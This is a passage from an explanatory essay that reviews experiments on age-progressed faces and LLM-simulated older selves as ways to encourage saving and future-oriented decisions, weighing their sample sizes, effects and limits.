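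Jamison and Wegener think society might have reason to protect future selves as it protects neighbours, for example by subsidising saving or requiring waiting periods before marriage. They don't go as far as recommending such policies, which would depend on more research and on society deciding what rights future selves have. But how people think of someone doesn't determine who that person is. Hershfield and others treat the same finding as a failure of imagination that a picture might correct. On their view, a saver who feels that she is giving money to a stranger is mistaken, because she will spend it herself. The brain scans are compatible with both views.

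### An older face

In 2011, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues reported four experiments in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*. In one, students wearing a virtual-reality headset looked into a virtual mirror and saw either their current face or the same face aged to about seventy. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between four uses, including retirement. In two others, people saw a picture of their current or aged face while choosing online what share of their pay to save, from nothing to 10 per cent.

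| Experiment | People analysed | Saved after seeing aged face | Saved after seeing current face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual mirror** | 50 | $172 | $80 |
| **Online, face smiles or frowns** | 40 | 6.76% of pay | 5.20% of pay |
| **Online, neutral face** | 38 | 6.17% of pay | 4.41% of pay |

The differences are between half and three quarters of a standard deviation, which is conventionally medium to large. The result with the mirror is statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. None of the three experiments had a group who saw no face, so it isn't clear how much the aged face encouraged saving and how much the current one discouraged it. In the second experiment, the current face even became sadder as people saved more.

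The remaining experiment bears most directly on whether the older person has to be *you*. Twenty-one students saw either their own aged face or another student's. To hide the purpose, the researchers pretended that the session had ended early and offered other surveys to fill the time. Students who had seen themselves were more willing to wait for larger rewards across three tasks, one of which paid them a third of the amount they had chosen in a randomly selected answer. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the group was too small to settle much. In all four experiments people chose during the encounter or soon afterwards, so Hershfield and colleagues could not say how long the effect lasts.

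*Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which used real savings and ran throughout August 2018. The researchers randomly divided 48,853 clients of a Mexican pension fund into two groups and sent both groups messages encouraging them to save. One group's messages also invited them to take a selfie and see it aged by about twenty years, and 28 per cent did so. Over the month, 1.7 per cent of the group invited to take selfies made a one-time contribution (412 people), against 1.5 per cent of the other group (355 people).

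That is 16 per cent more contributors, and the researchers calculate that the method would pay for itself many times over. But they had not planned to analyse one-time contributions separately, and they found no significant effect on the two outcomes they had registered, enrolling in regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. They also point out that the selfie may only have drawn attention to saving, without making people feel closer to the person in the picture.

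Seeing their own aged face can also make people feel less close to their future selves. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either a current photograph of themselves or one altered to look older. Those who saw the older face felt less close because it gave them more negative emotions towards their future selves.

### An older self who answers

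Language models now let people talk with a simulated older self. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) asked people aged 18 to 30 about their lives and what they hoped to have achieved by sixty. A program turned each person's answers into a life story, and a chatbot used the story to write messages as that person at sixty, beside an aged portrait of them. Each of the 344 people in the final sample talked to this character for ten to thirty minutes, filled in the questionnaire about their lives without the conversation, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or only answered the surveys before and after. The table shows the average change on seven-point scales.

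| | Older self | Questionnaire | Ordinary chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connection with future self** | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| **Anxiety** | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| **Consideration of future consequences** | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

After the conversation, people felt more connected to their future selves than people in any other group. They also felt less anxious, although the difference from the ordinary chatbot group was not quite significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they considered future consequences. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured everything immediately afterwards and didn't ask anyone to make a choice. A smaller follow-up with 92 participants, *Future You* (2025), compared text, a cloned voice and a talking portrait, and found that all three strengthened the connection by similar amounts.

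In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were weighing for the coming year, such as law school and medical school. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. The others talked for at least seven minutes to one or more animated versions of themselves, thirty years older, each of whom had supposedly taken one of the options. Some also met an older self who had taken a third path that the program invented to suit their goals.

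| Older selves they met | Change in preference | With older selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A only** | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| **Option B only** | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| **Both A and B** | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| **A, B and a new option C** | Chose something new | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Each group had about forty people, so the first row is a difference of about four people, and neither of the first two differences reached the usual level of significance. The last comparison is significant but easy to explain, because nobody had suggested a third path to the control group, and a friend's suggestion might have worked as well. The control group also came to feel more connected to their future selves, by about as much as the other groups. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check what they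 later did.

The best evidence on duration comes from van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self*. They assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands, most of them women, to three groups of 107. All the students set goals. One group then used a phone app for three weeks to interact with a version of themselves ten years older, another had three weekly virtual reality sessions with such a self, and the third got no further help.

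At the end of the three weeks, students in the first two groups pictured their future selves more vividly and felt more connected to them than the third group did, by between a third and half of a standard deviation. Six months later, much of this difference had faded, and a small advantage in how much they thought about the future had disappeared. The researchers found no effect on self-defeating behaviour, such as missing classes, or on impulsiveness or grades. Students in the virtual-reality group reported much more progress on their weekly goals, but not on their monthly ones. This may be because they also met a researcher every week who helped them set those goals.

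Feeling close to a future self may matter more than feeling similar to it. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, a 2024 study, compared only imagining an older self with also meeting one in virtual reality. Stronger feelings of connection helped people act on their intentions and, judging by the title, those who felt connected but different did better. People often feel this way about a friend, and it is roughly the relationship Thoma thought a deal between selves would need, somewhere between a stranger and the same person. But the study measured people's feelings about their later selves, and those feelings don't create an obligation.

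### A visitor with no news

A simulated older self cannot know which friendships a tattoo would lead to, as Bernstein's visitor could, or threaten to burn the savings, as the sixty-year-old with the time machine could. In the 2024 conversations, the character's past came from the user's own hopes, with details filled in by a language model instructed to treat the user as successful in their chosen career. A better language model would make the character more convincing but no better informed about the user's future.

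Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their characters "simulations, not prophecies", and designed every one to describe a path that had turned out well. Someone hesitating between medicine and engineering might therefore meet a contented doctor or a contented engineer, depending on her group. The simulated doctor would be just as contented if medicine were going to make the participant miserable, so the doctor's contentment is no evidence that she should study medicine. Changing her mind because of it would be a mistake, even if medicine happens to suit her. The conversation may still help her if it draws her attention to a consideration she had overlooked and can check for herself.

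There is a stronger case that an aged photograph improves decisions, because it reminds people that they will probably grow old and need money when they do. If a saver has neglected this because she never pictured it, the photograph may correct a mistake. But the people who chose online how much to save could already see how their choice would affect their income now and in retirement, so the face gave them no new financial information. It may have corrected a mistake, or it may simply have moved them. We can't tell which from the extra 1.5 to 2 per cent of pay they chose to save, because that depends on how much they ought to save.

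A simulated future self has no stake in the outcome and can't hold anything back, so a person can't negotiate with it, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that these encounters might help people to see personal decisions as negotiations between their present and future selves. In the Dutch virtual-reality sessions, students recorded questions as their present selves, pulled a lever to travel ten years ahead, and answered in the older body. This may help someone to think, as writing a letter to oneself might, but the student alone would propose and accept any terms the two selves agreed on.

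A simulated future self may serve someone else's interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that partners with certain employers and produces vivid older selves only for those employers' jobs. Users would get the advice from a simulation with their own face and voice, and might find it harder to resist than an ordinary advertisement. The researchers recommend showing people several possible futures by default and telling them clearly that none is a prediction.
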